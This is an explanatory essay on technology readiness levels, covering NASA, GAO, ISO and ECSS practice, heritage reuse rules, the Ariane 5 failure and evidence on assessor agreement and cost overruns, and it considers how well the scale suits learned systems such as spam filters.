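# Do readiness-level maturity scales work for learned systems?

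## What is a technology readiness level, and what is it used to decide?

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a rating from 1 to 9 of how far people have demonstrated a technology, and in what environment. At level 1, somebody has observed and reported a basic principle. At level 9, the finished system has done its job in real operation. NASA, the US space agency, devised the scale for spacecraft technology, and defence departments and research funders have since adopted it. *Appendix G Technology Assessment/Insertion*, in NASA's systems engineering handbook, defines a level as essentially "a description of the performance history" of a system or part. A level therefore records what has already happened in tests and in use.

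Agencies word the levels differently. The table below follows the generic version in the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A "breadboard" is a rough working assembly on a bench.

| Level | What the developers have shown | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, observed and reported | None (published research) |
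| 2 | A concept or application, worked out on paper | None (analysis) |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Laboratory, alongside analysis |
| 4 | A component or breadboard works | Laboratory |
| 5 | A component or breadboard works with realistic supporting parts | Relevant |
| 6 | A prototype or model of the system or subsystem works | Relevant |
| 7 | A prototype of the system works | Operational |
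| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | Expected range of operating conditions |
| 9 | The finished system succeeds in actual missions | Operational |

The levels differ largely in the test environment, shown in the right-hand column. A laboratory test shows that the principle holds, without regard to the surroundings the product will face. The operational environment is the full set of conditions in which people will use the technology. The relevant environment falls between the two and is the smallest part of the operational environment needed to show that critical functions work. *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) describes it as a subset that engineers simulate on the ground to stress the new feature. GAO advises assessors to derive it from the operating conditions that put the technology at risk, so someone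 must decide before the test which conditions could make the technology fail.

### From seven levels to an international standard

Technology readiness levels grew out of the checks that precede a flight. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017), a history of the scale, reports that in 1969 NASA planners working on space stations to follow Apollo suggested a similar review of whether the technology was ready for such a programme to begin. A NASA researcher drew up seven levels in 1974, but they were not formally defined until 1989. The levels were meant to address the problem that research groups produced new components which missions too often did not use. When NASA managers compared successful and failed transfers, they found that the successful projects had brought their technology close to flight readiness before handing it over.

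John Mankins of NASA added levels 8 and 9, and in 1995 published a white paper that discussed each of the nine levels and gave examples. The National Research Council's *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* (2008) summarises the examples, which include a new solar panel material tested in a vacuum chamber at level 5 and the Mars Pathfinder rover at level 7. One of the level 9 examples is a new artificial intelligence tool running in mission control at Johnson Space Center, so the idea of rating AI on this scale is about as old as the nine-level version.

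The scale spread beyond the space industry in 1999, when GAO, the US government's audit office, applied it to American weapons programmes. GAO found that the Department of Defense had been taking on technologies from as low as level 2. According to Héder's summary of the findings, bringing these technologies to maturity afterwards accounted for most of the extra cost and delay. GAO recommended that the department acquire nothing below level 7, and the department adopted the scale. The European Space Agency adopted it in the mid-2000s. In 2011 an expert group advised the European Commission to use readiness levels across its research funding, and by 2014 parts of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, set the start and end points of projects by level. Héder criticises this last step because, outside a few fields such as space and weapons, the Commission supplied no guidelines for deciding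 what counts as reaching a level.

The International Organization for Standardization published its own version, ISO 16290, in 2013 and changed some of the levels. According to ECSS's *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017), a handbook from the body that writes European space standards, ISO's level 5 is a new intermediate step for models below full scale. ISO's level 6 matches Mankins's level 5, and its level 7 matches his level 6. ISO dropped Mankins's level 7, a prototype demonstrated in space. ECSS regards the scale as globally harmonised, but NASA had kept its own definitions when Héder wrote, so a NASA "level 6" can rest on different evidence from a European one.

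### One mirror, assessed

In a readiness assessment, assessors review evidence and assign a level. Beauchamp and Frerking, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, illustrate this with a proposed space telescope that would observe near-infrared light at 30 kelvin (about −243 °C), using a six-metre mirror that unfolds from several petals.

The developer and the customer first agree on the requirements they will rate the mirror against: how well it must perform, in what conditions and for how long. They then identify what is new, because only new technology receives a level. A support structure that stays within the bounds of earlier, proven designs counts as "standard engineering" and is not rated. Next, they decide how much of the telescope they have to assemble for a fair test. They prefer the smallest assembly that will do, because it is cheapest.

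In the example, the critical function is the optical performance of a single petal in the cold, which depends largely on the material. So at level 5, the developers make a series of one-metre mirrors from different materials, cool them to 30 kelvin, measure their performance and extrapolate to the full mirror. The assessors need to see test results that agree with the developers' predictions, an account of what changes with scale, and predictions for the next phase. Level 6 would require a high-fidelity prototype that addresses all the critical problems of scale, and tests showing that it withstands whatever limits its life.

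The requirement that results match predictions matters because a one-metre mirror that merely works is little evidence that a six-metre one will. If the smaller mirror deforms by the amount the engineers calculated, they have some reason to trust the same calculation for the larger one, which they have not yet built.

ECSS calls for assessment by experts from outside the developer's engineering team, and keeps the roles of requester, technology supplier and assessor separate. GAO wants the assessors to interview the test officials, to check that both the test article and the test environment were acceptable, and to record any disagreement in the report. At low readiness levels, developers may assess their own technology. Assessments still require judgement. NASA concedes that even with clear definitions, somebody must decide whether an object is close enough to a prototype to count as one.

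A technology can take decades to reach the top of the scale. Beauchamp and Frerking trace the history of a Mars landing aid that finds a spacecraft's position by matching camera images against a map made from orbit. Engineers explored the concept in 1989. It reached level 4 in 2007, when they processed data recorded on a sounding rocket flight, and level 6 in 2015, after they ran a prototype in real time on a helicopter over many kinds of terrain. It reached level 9 in 2021, when it guided a rover down to Mars.

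### Why the least mature part sets the level

A telescope has many parts, and assessors do not average them. Beauchamp and Frerking call the rule "weakest link": the level of an assembly can be no higher than the lowest level among its new elements. In symbols, if the elements have levels *L*₁ to *L*ₙ, then

*L*(system) ≤ min(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ).

If one element of a spacecraft is at level 2, the whole spacecraft is at level 2, even if every other element is more mature. This makes sense for a mission that needs every critical part to work. With an average, nine finished components could hide a tenth that exists only on paper and will delay the launch. Averaging would also treat the steps between levels as equal in size, but according to Mankins, as Héder reports, costs multiply from one level to the next through most of the scale and peak at level 8.

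The rule sets a maximum, so the true level may be lower. If engineers have never joined the parts, NASA rates the whole below its parts, by an amount that depends on how complicated the joining is. Components that work well alone can interfere with one another electrically, for instance. For the same reason, Beauchamp and Frerking cap any component tested in isolation at level 5. They let a system count as level 6 without a full system test only if every new component has reached level 5 against the system's own requirements, and analysis shows that all the connections are standard engineering and that no new behaviour appears in combination.

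### What the number is for

The level helps managers decide whether a project can adopt a technology without undue risk to its cost and schedule. At NASA, new technology should reach level 6 by the preliminary design review, when a project commits to a design. US law forbids a major defence programme to enter full development until the responsible official certifies, based on an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. GAO prefers level 7 but accepts level 6 for spacecraft because testing in space is often impractical. When a technology falls short, the manager can look for a more mature alternative, ask the user to relax the requirements, or pay for more development. In slides on the Webb space telescope, NASA (2013) argues that the sooner a team demonstrates the required maturity, the sooner it retires the associated cost and schedule risks.

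The scale was not designed to predict how reliable a system will be in service. GAO states that an assessment does not assign a level of risk to a project or determine whether the system will meet its performance goals. According to ECSS, European space projects stop using the levels once detailed design begins, and manage the remaining concerns through a list of critical items. Even for level 9, ECSS asks only for successful commissioning and a report from orbit, and treats the length of operation so far as additional information that assessors may consider.

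The scale does cover durability. Under NASA's guide, developers identify at level 4 what limits a part's life, and they complete life tests by level 8. But these tests cover wear under stated conditions, and no level corresponds to a rate of failure.

### Learned systems

A learned system is one whose behaviour its developers fit to data instead of writing out as rules. To build an email spam filter, for example, developers collect a large number of messages that people have already marked as junk or wanted, which are called the training data. A fitting procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the filter until its sorting mostly agrees with those marks. The filter may end up treating messages that mention lotteries as junk, even though nobody wrote a rule against them.

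The input distribution is how often each kind of input, with its correct answer, occurs in a given setting. A probate lawyer receives many messages about inheritances and bank transfers, and most are genuine. If a student receives a message with the same phrases, it is probably fraudulent. The same fraud filter can have quite different error rates for the lawyer and the student, because its measured accuracy depends on the mail it is tested on as well as on the filter itself.

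Writers on readiness levels have always had difficulty with software. NASA removed the software levels from its assessment guide after finding that they were not standard among software engineers. GAO lists separate evidence for software, which at level 4 can be a prototype processing "fully representative data sets". This is hard to apply to a spam filter because it is unclear whose mail would be representative.

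A readiness level is also easily confused with clearance, certification or deployment. Clearance or certification is a regulator's permission to sell or use a system, under the rules for that product. Deployment means only that somebody has put the system to use. A company can switch on a new spam filter for a million customers without involving an assessor or regulator, but this does not bring the filter to level 9, which requires documented success against stated requirements. Level 9 also does not mean that a product will sell, although Héder finds European policy documents that treat progress from level 1 to level 9 as progress from idea to market.

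When people ask whether readiness levels work for learned systems, they tend to run three questions together. The first is whether two competent teams, given the same evidence, would assign the same level. This was already hard for hardware. Beauchamp and Frerking list technologists who overestimated readiness, flight projects that were too cautious, and practice that varied between NASA centres. The second question is whether technologies with higher levels go on to cause fewer overruns or failures. Assessors could agree perfectly on a level that predicts neither. The third is whether a level that was right on the day of the assessment is still right a year later. Héder points out that space hardly changes as a place to operate, while software has to work in surroundings that do. A mirror that performs at 30 kelvin will meet the same cold next year, whereas a spam filter has to deal with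 spammers who rewrite their messages to get past it.

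## Do readiness scales assume that maturity stays fixed?

The official rules tie a readiness level to the conditions under which it was assessed, despite the common complaint that the scales treat maturity as permanent and keep a technology at level 9 whatever later happens to it or around it. According to ECSS, a level holds for one element, at one point in time and in one defined environment. If those conditions change, assessors should grade the element again, and a technology at level 9 in one application may be as low as level 4 in another. ISO's *Space systems — Definition of the Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* (2013) has a very similar rule, which ISO kept when it last reviewed the standard. NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* (Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a technology proven in low Earth orbit, which is at level 9 for an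 Earth-observing mission but may be at level 4 for a Venus lander.

A level can also fall when nobody has moved the technology. ISO mentions electronic parts becoming obsolete and skills being lost when specialist organisations close. ISO counts a technology as mature only if people can reliably make it again, so the level falls even though the units already in orbit work as well as before. Learned systems need a broader idea of change. A spam filter can get worse because spammers have changed their messages, even though its developers can still copy it perfectly. ECSS lists the operational environment among the conditions that may change, but both bodies expect the question of whether a level still holds to come up mainly when somebody wants to rebuild or reuse the element.

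### Reusing a proven component

A heritage component is one that engineers have proven in one project and want to reuse in another. ECSS sorts components into four categories, the last for new products.

| Category | What the new project wants to use | Further qualification | Readiness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An unmodified product from the same maker and processes, which has passed tests at least as severe as the new project requires | None | The existing assessment stands |
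| B | An unmodified product whose earlier tests were less severe than the new requirements, or different from them | Extra tests, case by case | 6 |
| C | A product with a change to its design, parts, materials, tools, processes or supplier | Extra tests or a full programme, depending on the change | None until a new assessment, which can give 4 to 6 |
| D | A newly designed product | Full programme | None until an assessment |

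Few components qualify for category A. If a different supplier makes the same part to the same drawings, the part falls into category C and has no level until assessors look at it again. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center is about as strict, according to Kimmel and colleagues. A component keeps level 9 there only if its build and environment are the same and the team supports the claim with flight history. It gets level 7 if it differs from the flown component in ways that engineers don't expect to matter. If every component has flown, but never in this combination, the system gets level 8 at most.

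ECSS has a second table for components that have reached at least level 7 and are moving to a new environment. The component's level then depends on whether the new conditions affect its critical functions. Suppose the folding telescope mirror from NASA's example had flown successfully at 30 kelvin. On a second mission with the same or milder conditions, it would keep its level. If the second mission added radiation that did not affect the optics, the mirror would drop to level 5 or 6, because the operational environment would be harsher but the relevant environment would not. If the mirror had to work at 10 kelvin, it would drop to level 4 or lower, because nobody would have shown that the optics work at that temperature.

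The two ECSS tables can give different readiness levels. The unmodified mirror at 10 kelvin fits the description of category B, which would put it at level 6, but the second table caps it at level 4. ECSS provides no rule for choosing between the tables, so two competent assessors could disagree about the mirror without either making a mistake.

NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion* lowers a heritage system to level 5, "at least initially", if its architecture and environment have changed. Further analysis may show that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones for level 6 or 7. NASA considers it most important to recognise that the system is no longer at level 9.

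NASA's level 5 and the level 6 that ECSS gives to category B may require much the same evidence, although NASA's looks stricter. ECSS uses ISO's scale, and it equates ISO's level 6 with level 5 on the older NASA scale. That conversion is uncertain, because ISO's level 6 requires a model that demonstrates the critical functions in a relevant environment, which is close to NASA's wording for its own level 6. ECSS treats the two scales as equivalent up to level 4, so its limit of 4 for the harshest moves agrees with NASA's Venus example. Above level 4, a rating is hard to interpret unless the assessor states which scale it uses.

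### Changing the code

ISO's definitions treat the element under assessment as a physical part and do not address software. ECSS applies the same nine levels to software, with its own requirements for each. It distinguishes between adapting a general-purpose program through its settings and modifying its source code. A program with modified source code loses the level it had, and ECSS expects a new assessment to put it at about 4 or 5. Unmodified code can also need more work. To reuse a module prepared for a low-criticality function where a failure would have worse consequences, engineers must re-engineer it to the higher standard.

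The rule is strict, but it applies only when somebody edits the code. Developers can retrain a spam filter on new messages, changing all the fitted numbers that determine which messages it blocks, without editing its source code. Read literally, ECSS's definitions would class this as an adaptation without code modification, and the filter could keep its level. ECSS wrote the rule for ordinary space software, so this gap in its coverage is not a considered judgement about learned systems.

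### How a level becomes permanent in practice

The rules require reassessment when conditions change, but the scheduled assessments stop early in a project's life. Kimmel and colleagues recommend three assessments during the planning of a NASA mission, the last at the preliminary design review, when the spacecraft still exists mostly as drawings. They provide detailed assessment questions for levels 1 to 7 but not for levels 8 and 9, because the project's own flight reviews cover those.

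European projects also stop using the levels once detailed design begins, and ECSS's chart of the project phases shows later assessments as an opportunity for "following projects". A component in service therefore gets a new rating if engineers want to use it in another project or have to redesign it after something goes wrong. Ground software comes closest to an exception, because ECSS describes periodic reviews of ground systems, for example once a year. It uses these reviews to award level 9 but does not describe using them to withdraw it.

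Spacecraft engineers keep looking for faults at this point. They track critical items, investigate anomalies and watch the data the spacecraft sends back, but they do not express what they learn as a new readiness level. This is reasonable for most space hardware, since the decision to adopt the technology has already been made and the surroundings change little. But the old level remains on file, and the next project may find a component listed as "level 9" without the conditions that rating applied to.

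NASA warns that reused systems often need new development, and that key steps can get too little attention if a project fails to allow for it. In *TRL & Heritage*, a talk by a chief technologist at Goddard, Johnson (2021) says that using heritage systems raises the readiness level and lowers cost and risk, "except when it doesn't". His example is a sample-return capsule whose parachutes failed when it came back to Earth in September 2004. The likely cause was a design error in the orientation of the gravity switches in a heritage electronics unit. Johnson argues that demonstrating the unit at system or subsystem level, as readiness level 6 requires, would probably have saved the mission. He advises teams to ask whether the environment, connections, intended use and mission length are the same as before.

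### Ariane 5: old software on a new flight path

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The heads of the European Space Agency and the French space agency immediately set up an independent inquiry, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a guidance unit that was practically the same as the one used on Ariane 4, particularly in its software.

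Ariane 5 carried two of these units to measure its orientation and movement, one active and the other running as a backup with identical hardware and software. Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and had no use after liftoff. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, instead of waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it. The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

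The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. A larger value would cause an error, and the specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The developers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the computer. They reasoned that each of the three either had a physical limit or left a large margin of safety. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept it well within the range.

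Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the value exceeded the limit and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, running the same code, failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up under aerodynamic forces.

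No part had worn out, and the software would have done the same thing on an Ariane 4 if one had ever flown that path. The engineers had taken the unit's successful record as evidence that it was reliable in general, but the record covered only Ariane 4 flight paths.

The Ariane 5 engineers had several chances to find the error in the guidance unit's software. They tested the unit under harsher environmental conditions than they expected in flight. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. In 1992 the partners also decided to use simulated guidance units in tests of the whole control system, partly because they considered the real ones fully qualified. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted that their reasons were technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier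 use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. After the accident, engineers ran the software in a simulation with the actual flight path, and it failed in the same way.

The board did not discuss readiness levels, and ECSS published its handbook two decades later, but the heritage categories might not have caught the problem anyway. An assessor who compared the two flight paths would have put the guidance unit in category B or C and called for more tests. However, ECSS tells assessors to compare the earlier tests with the new project's specifications, and these did not include the flight path. An assessor who worked only from the documents would have seen an almost unchanged unit that had passed tests more severe than the new project required. That nearly fits category A, in which the existing assessment stands.

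The downgrade rules therefore work only if somebody has already recognised which condition matters. Several of the board's recommendations address this. It recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and explicitly stating every restriction on the use of equipment that contains software. It also asked reviewers to identify and check the code's assumptions about the values it would receive. For Ariane 5, such a check would have been fairly easy, because the dangerous condition was a single number with a known limit. But the inputs to a learned system, such as emails, often cannot be ranked by severity.

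The space agencies' rules on reuse therefore do not assume that maturity stays fixed, and they take level 9 away more readily than many critics suppose. The criticism better fits projects that treat a component's record as a property of the component. Two accidents cannot show how common this is, though NASA evidently considers it common enough to warn its engineers. The rules are partly to blame, because they set no expiry date for a level and schedule no reassessment in service. They rely on somebody proposing to reuse, rebuild or redesign the component. A spam filter running the same code in the same office could remain at level 9 for years while the mail it receives changes. Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), a later framework for learned systems, adds planned returns to lower levels.

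## How well do readiness levels work for the hardware they were made for?

For hardware, a low readiness level is a useful warning, because programmes that start with immature technology tend to cost more and finish later than those that start with mature technology. But the evidence is thin for a scale that NASA devised in the 1970s. Much of it comes from the same few American agencies, and very few researchers have measured whether assessors give the same technology the same level. Any scale for learned systems should be compared with this mixed record.

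### What engineers find hardest

Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology Readiness Levels at 40*, interviewed 19 people at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google. All of them had used the scale and worked with hardware, including the two from Google, who developed consumer electronics. The researchers sorted the interviewees' complaints into 15 challenges, of which seven were about the complexity of systems, six about planning and review, and two about the validity of the assessment.

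*A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* (Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues, 2016) asked each respondent to pick the most and least critical challenges in each of 15 sets of five. Each challenge appeared five times, so one person's score for it could range from −5 to +5. The table gives the average scores for the 113 people who completed the ranking.

| Challenge | Group | Average score |
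|---|---|---|
| Integrating the parts | System complexity | 1.83 |
| Maturity of the interfaces between parts | System complexity | 1.47 |
| New parts or a new environment for a proven system | System complexity | 1.30 |
| Maturity of the system as a whole | System complexity | 0.88 |
| Likelihood of reaching the next level | Planning and review | 0.35 |
| Imprecise definitions of the levels | Assessment validity | 0.35 |
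| Effort needed to reach the next level | Planning and review | 0.26 |
| Choosing which parts to assess | System complexity | 0.24 |
| Subjective ratings | Assessment validity | 0.15 |
| Matching levels to a project's decision points | Planning and review | −0.23 |
| Waivers for technology that falls short | Planning and review | −0.81 |
| Deciding how to act on low levels | System complexity | −0.82 |
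| Back-up plans | Planning and review | −0.84 |
| Planning future products | Planning and review | −1.47 |
| Displaying the results | System complexity | −2.67 |

The top four all concern the step from single parts to a working system. An Alstom engineer told Olechowski and colleagues that a technology is not ready "unless it integrates with what's around it", but Alstom had not found a way to include integration in its assessments. A BP manager described a blowout preventer that was rated level 3 because its new valves were at level 3, and a system takes the level of its least mature part. A quick test in a pressure chamber would have raised the valves to level 5. The low rating alarmed senior management and did not show that the problem was easy to fix.

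Changes to a proven system rank third, even though NASA and ECSS both have rules for them. NASA staff said in interviews that they were still considering whether a level 9 vehicle loses its level when engineers replace one part with a less mature one. Even without such a change, a rating may stay valid for only one to six months, according to experts cited by GAO, depending on the technology and how fast it evolves.

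The ranking may partly reflect who answered the survey. Tomaschek and colleagues invited about 5,370 members of the International Council on Systems Engineering and received 190 responses by all routes. Systems engineers specialise in making parts work together, so they might well rank these problems above others. The method compares the challenges only with one another, so it cannot show how serious any of them is. *Technology readiness levels*, a follow-up by Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020), also puts system complexity first, but it draws on 19 interviews at seven organisations and apparently on the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation.

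### Whether assessors agree

Engineers are divided on how much subjectivity matters in readiness assessments. The survey's respondents picked it as the most critical problem 123 times and as the least critical 106 times. A manager at John Deere said that "inevitably the person who favors the technology" gives it a higher level than everyone else. At Bombardier, reviewers who had read the same definition disagreed about whether it required a physical test or a simulation.

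Disagreements of this kind can be large. *Use of TRL in the systems engineering toolbox* (Bakke and Haskins, 2018) describes a 2009 study in which technology developers and managers received the same data but gave readiness ratings three levels apart, the difference between a rough assembly on a laboratory bench and a prototype in its operational environment. They disagreed partly about the relevant environment. The developers tended to think tests in real conditions were too expensive, while the managers considered simulations too poor a substitute.

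NASA had a similar problem with its Earth science missions. *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions* (Leete, Romero and colleagues) reports that in 2011 managers noticed "significant inconsistencies" between instrument teams, which had used informal processes and applied the definitions differently. In 2013 a working group from three NASA centres asked the developers of 14 instruments to fill in a common workbook, with questions for each level, and then reviewed the answers. One team gave ordinary flight software the lowest level in its system because nobody had started writing it.

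The group found the exercise useful but decided that the questions did not give enough confidence in the levels, so it replaced the questions with a table of evidence. Leete and colleagues report no measure of agreement, so it is unclear how much more consistent the workbook made the ratings.

Townes measured how well ratings agreed in a very small pilot study, reported in *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*. The scale rewrites NASA's definitions for use in universities, adds a level 0 for bare ideas, and gives examples for drugs, medical devices and other products. Townes invited 22 people to rate ten technologies from summaries of one or two pages. Five responded, and four of them rated all ten technologies twice, at least two weeks apart.

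The four raters rarely agreed in the first round. They gave one technology levels 1, 3, 5 and 8. Across the ten technologies, two raters chose the same level in only six of 60 pairwise comparisons. Townes measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 when two ratings of the same technology are no more alike than ratings of different technologies. It was about 0 in the first round and 0.21 in the second, and neither result was statistically significant. The raters agreed better with their own earlier ratings, at about 0.56.

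Townes concludes that a rewritten scale can reduce variation between users, but the pilot cannot show this because nobody rated the same technologies on NASA's original scale. The pilot is also a poor guide to a proper readiness assessment, in which assessors see test reports and can question the engineers. Its raters worked from short summaries, which leave much more to guesswork.

Bakke and Haskins asked people in product development to match 18 typical statements to the levels without looking up the definitions. They did best on levels 1 and 9, with 57% correct, and were most confused about levels 5 to 7. Most knew little about the scale, so the survey mainly shows that the definitions are not intuitive. Still, NASA and the Department of Defense use two of the confusing levels, 6 and 7, to decide whether to commit to a design. None of these studies ran the test that would settle the matter,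 which is to give trained, independent assessors a full file of evidence and compare the levels they assign.

### Whether low levels predict overruns

GAO bases much of its case on four products from its 1999 report. The Comanche helicopter began development with five key technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its cost grew by 101% and its schedule by 120%. An anti-armour munition began with five technologies at levels 2 and 3, and its cost grew by 88% and its schedule by 62%. A Hughes satellite with a new solar array at level 6 and a Jaguar car with two new technologies at level 8 had no cost growth or delay.

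GAO's four products are too few to support its general conclusion that the levels reliably indicate a technology's eventual success. Both failures were military products with five new technologies each, while both successes were commercial products with one or two. GAO notes that changes to the Comanche's scope, funding and pace added to its overruns. As Héder points out, the Department of Defense was not using the scale at the time, so GAO applied it in retrospect to programmes whose troubles were already known.

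Larger comparisons support the same conclusion. The first row below comes from a study that Olechowski and colleagues cite, and the others come from a review by Bakke and Haskins.

| Programmes compared | More mature at the start | Less mature at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 62 US defence programmes, divided at level 7 | Practically on time and on budget | Development cost up 32%, 20 months late |
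| Programmes in studies by Meier (2008) and Katz and colleagues (2015), divided at level 7 | Cost up 4.8% | Cost up 34.9% |
| Programmes in a study by Dacus (2012), divided by how far their least mature technology fell short of level 8 | Cost up 3.2%, 7.7 months late | Cost up 35.5%, 31.2 months late |

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, related spacecraft delays to the average readiness level of the technology on board. In a later version, they proposed that managers plan for the average delay at each level. According to Bakke and Haskins, this means adding about 30% to the schedule for technology at level 6. NASA wants technology to reach that level by the preliminary design review, so even projects that meet its standard can be expected to run late. Conrow (2011) questioned the model in a comment, *Technology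 Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, which examined its assertions about schedule risk and the probability distributions behind them.

These results are not fully independent. Bakke and Haskins list seven studies, including the work of Dubos, Meier and Katz, that took their numbers from one NASA database or built on a single earlier analysis of NASA's cost growth. The several studies that find an overrun of about a third are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each had used a separate sample.

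Ambition is another confounder, because managers accept immature technology when they want performance that nothing available can provide, and such programmes may overrun for other reasons too. GAO describes managers choosing immature technology because its promised performance helps them win funding. Overruns are measured against the budget, and the same optimism could easily make that budget too low. Meier found that growing requirements did the most damage, with immature technology as a contributing factor. Katz and colleagues found that the maturity of the design at a later review was more relevant to delays than the readiness level.

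Levels may also predict overruns even if assessments do little to prevent them. Olechowski and colleagues cite a study by Azizian, Sarkani and Mazzuchi that found no significant correlation between holding a formal assessment and how well a programme performed. One plausible reason is that projects can go ahead even when their technology falls short. At BP, a team in this position can ask for a waiver, which needs 15 signatures. Most of the other organisations had no formal procedure for such cases.

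Few researchers have tested the levels as a forecasting tool. Kenley and El-Khoury (2012) found that some forecasting methods based on the levels did better than fixed estimates, but warned that the methods might have "overlearned" the one dataset they used. Starting a programme with technology below about level 6 or 7 probably does increase costs and delays, since somebody has to finish developing it during the programme. It is uncertain how much of the extra third in cost comes from this.

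### Why the levels do not add up

Readiness levels are ordinal, which means that their order is meaningful but the distances between them are not. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ordinal scales from interval scales, which have equal steps, and ratio scales, which also have a true zero. Thomas (2019), in *Mathematization, Not Measurement*, criticises Stevens's scheme but notes that it is still widely used. Townes suggests that adding a level 0 turns readiness into a ratio scale. This is a mistake, because adding a level doesn't make the steps equal.

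The steps between readiness levels differ in cost, which is one reason not to average the levels. Héder cites a chief scientist at Boeing who found that most projects reach level 6 before the company has committed 10% of the total funds.

The best-known attempt at such arithmetic is the System Readiness Level, which Brian Sauser and co-authors developed to address the problems with integration. One of their motivating examples was the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost because some components used metric units and others imperial ones. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez combine the readiness level of each component with an integration readiness level, also from 1 to 9, for each interface. In the usual form of the calculation, engineers divide all the levels by 9, so that they run up to 1. If *T*ⱼ is the level of component *j* and *I*ᵢⱼ is the level of its interface with component *i*, then component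 *i* scores

*S*ᵢ = (Σⱼ *I*ᵢⱼ × *T*ⱼ) / *m*ᵢ.

Here *m*ᵢ is the number of connections that component *i* has, including one with itself that counts as 1. The index for the whole system is the average of these scores.

System A has two components, at levels 6 and 7, and an interface at level 6. The first component scores (0.667 + 0.667 × 0.778) / 2 = 0.59 and the second scores 0.61, so the index is 0.60. The table adds two more systems.

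| System | Component levels | Interface level | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 and 7 | 6 | 0.60 |
| B | 4 and 8 | 6 | 0.56 |
| C | 9 and 9 | 1 | 0.56 |

A appears to be more mature than B. But the numbers 1 to 9 only record the order of the levels, and any other increasing numbers would do the same. In 2009 Conrow estimated a set of weights for the levels, which Bakke and Haskins report as 1.14 for level 4, 2.74 for level 6, 4.26 for level 7 and 6.81 for level 8. With these weights, A's two components (levels 6 and 7) add up to 7.00 and B's (levels 4 and 8) to 7.95. Since the interfaces are the same, B now scores about 14% higher than A. Only the numbers assigned to the levels have changed, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice.

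Both of System C's components have flown, but engineers have barely begun to connect them. The index gives C the same score as B because the mature components offset the immature interface in the calculation, though they would not in practice.

Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, objects that several major defence programmes adopted the System Readiness Level (SRL) index without enough scrutiny of its realism or its mathematics. Matrix operations make the index look quantitative, although the levels that go into it are ordinal. Kujawski (2010) had already argued against it at a defence industry conference, in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*. Engineers at John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that they had started on the calculation and "it didn't work". A NASA technologist said that everybody wanted a measure for whole systems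 but nobody had produced a useful one. The question is still open. Popovich (2026), a spacecraft engineer at Northrop Grumman, asked in a January presentation whether system and integration levels could convey maturity better.

The same objection applies to research that uses average levels to predict delays. Dubos and Saleh compared spacecraft with the same average but a different mix of technologies. In one example, six instruments were all at level 6, and in the other they were at levels 4, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 8. The spacecraft with the mixed set was more likely to be late. When Bakke and Haskins applied Conrow's weights, the mixed set came out as more mature, with an average of 3.4 against 2.7. A higher average can go with a greater risk of delay because a spacecraft cannot be finished until its slowest instrument is ready.

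Taking the lowest level avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the levels. A's least mature component ranks above B's whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. Dacus's measure in the table of overruns works the same way, because the largest shortfall always belongs to the least mature technology. But the lowest level leaves out everything else, including how hard it would be to raise.

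### What the scale lost as it spread

Héder argues that the scale became less precise as it moved from NASA to European research funding. NASA's 1989 version set different thresholds for different kinds of component. Electronics could fly at level 5, while propulsion had to reach level 6 and preferably level 7. NASA's research programmes also overlapped, with basic programmes covering levels 1 to 4 and more focused ones levels 3 to 7, so a technology did not have to move from one to the other at a fixed point. The EU's research programme adopted neither practice.

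NASA also expected many technologies to fail, and its 1991 plan assumed that managers would end enough basic projects each year to free 15 to 20% of the budget. The expert group that advised the European Commission seems to have regarded almost any loss as a fault in the system. Héder shows that this is unrealistic by calculating that 43% of technologies would get from level 1 to level 9 if only 10% dropped out at each of the eight steps. Héder predicted confusion and abuse by applicants for funding, but had no data on results because hardly any of the projects had finished by 2017.

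Héder also argues that the scale could give European countries, which have very different engineering traditions, a shared vocabulary that helps them work together, if each field had its own guidelines. He adds that assessments encourage people to test their technology and document the results. Olechowski and colleagues found the levels particularly useful for planning when a research group should hand its work to a project team. These uses don't require the steps between levels to be equal, or assessors to agree very closely.

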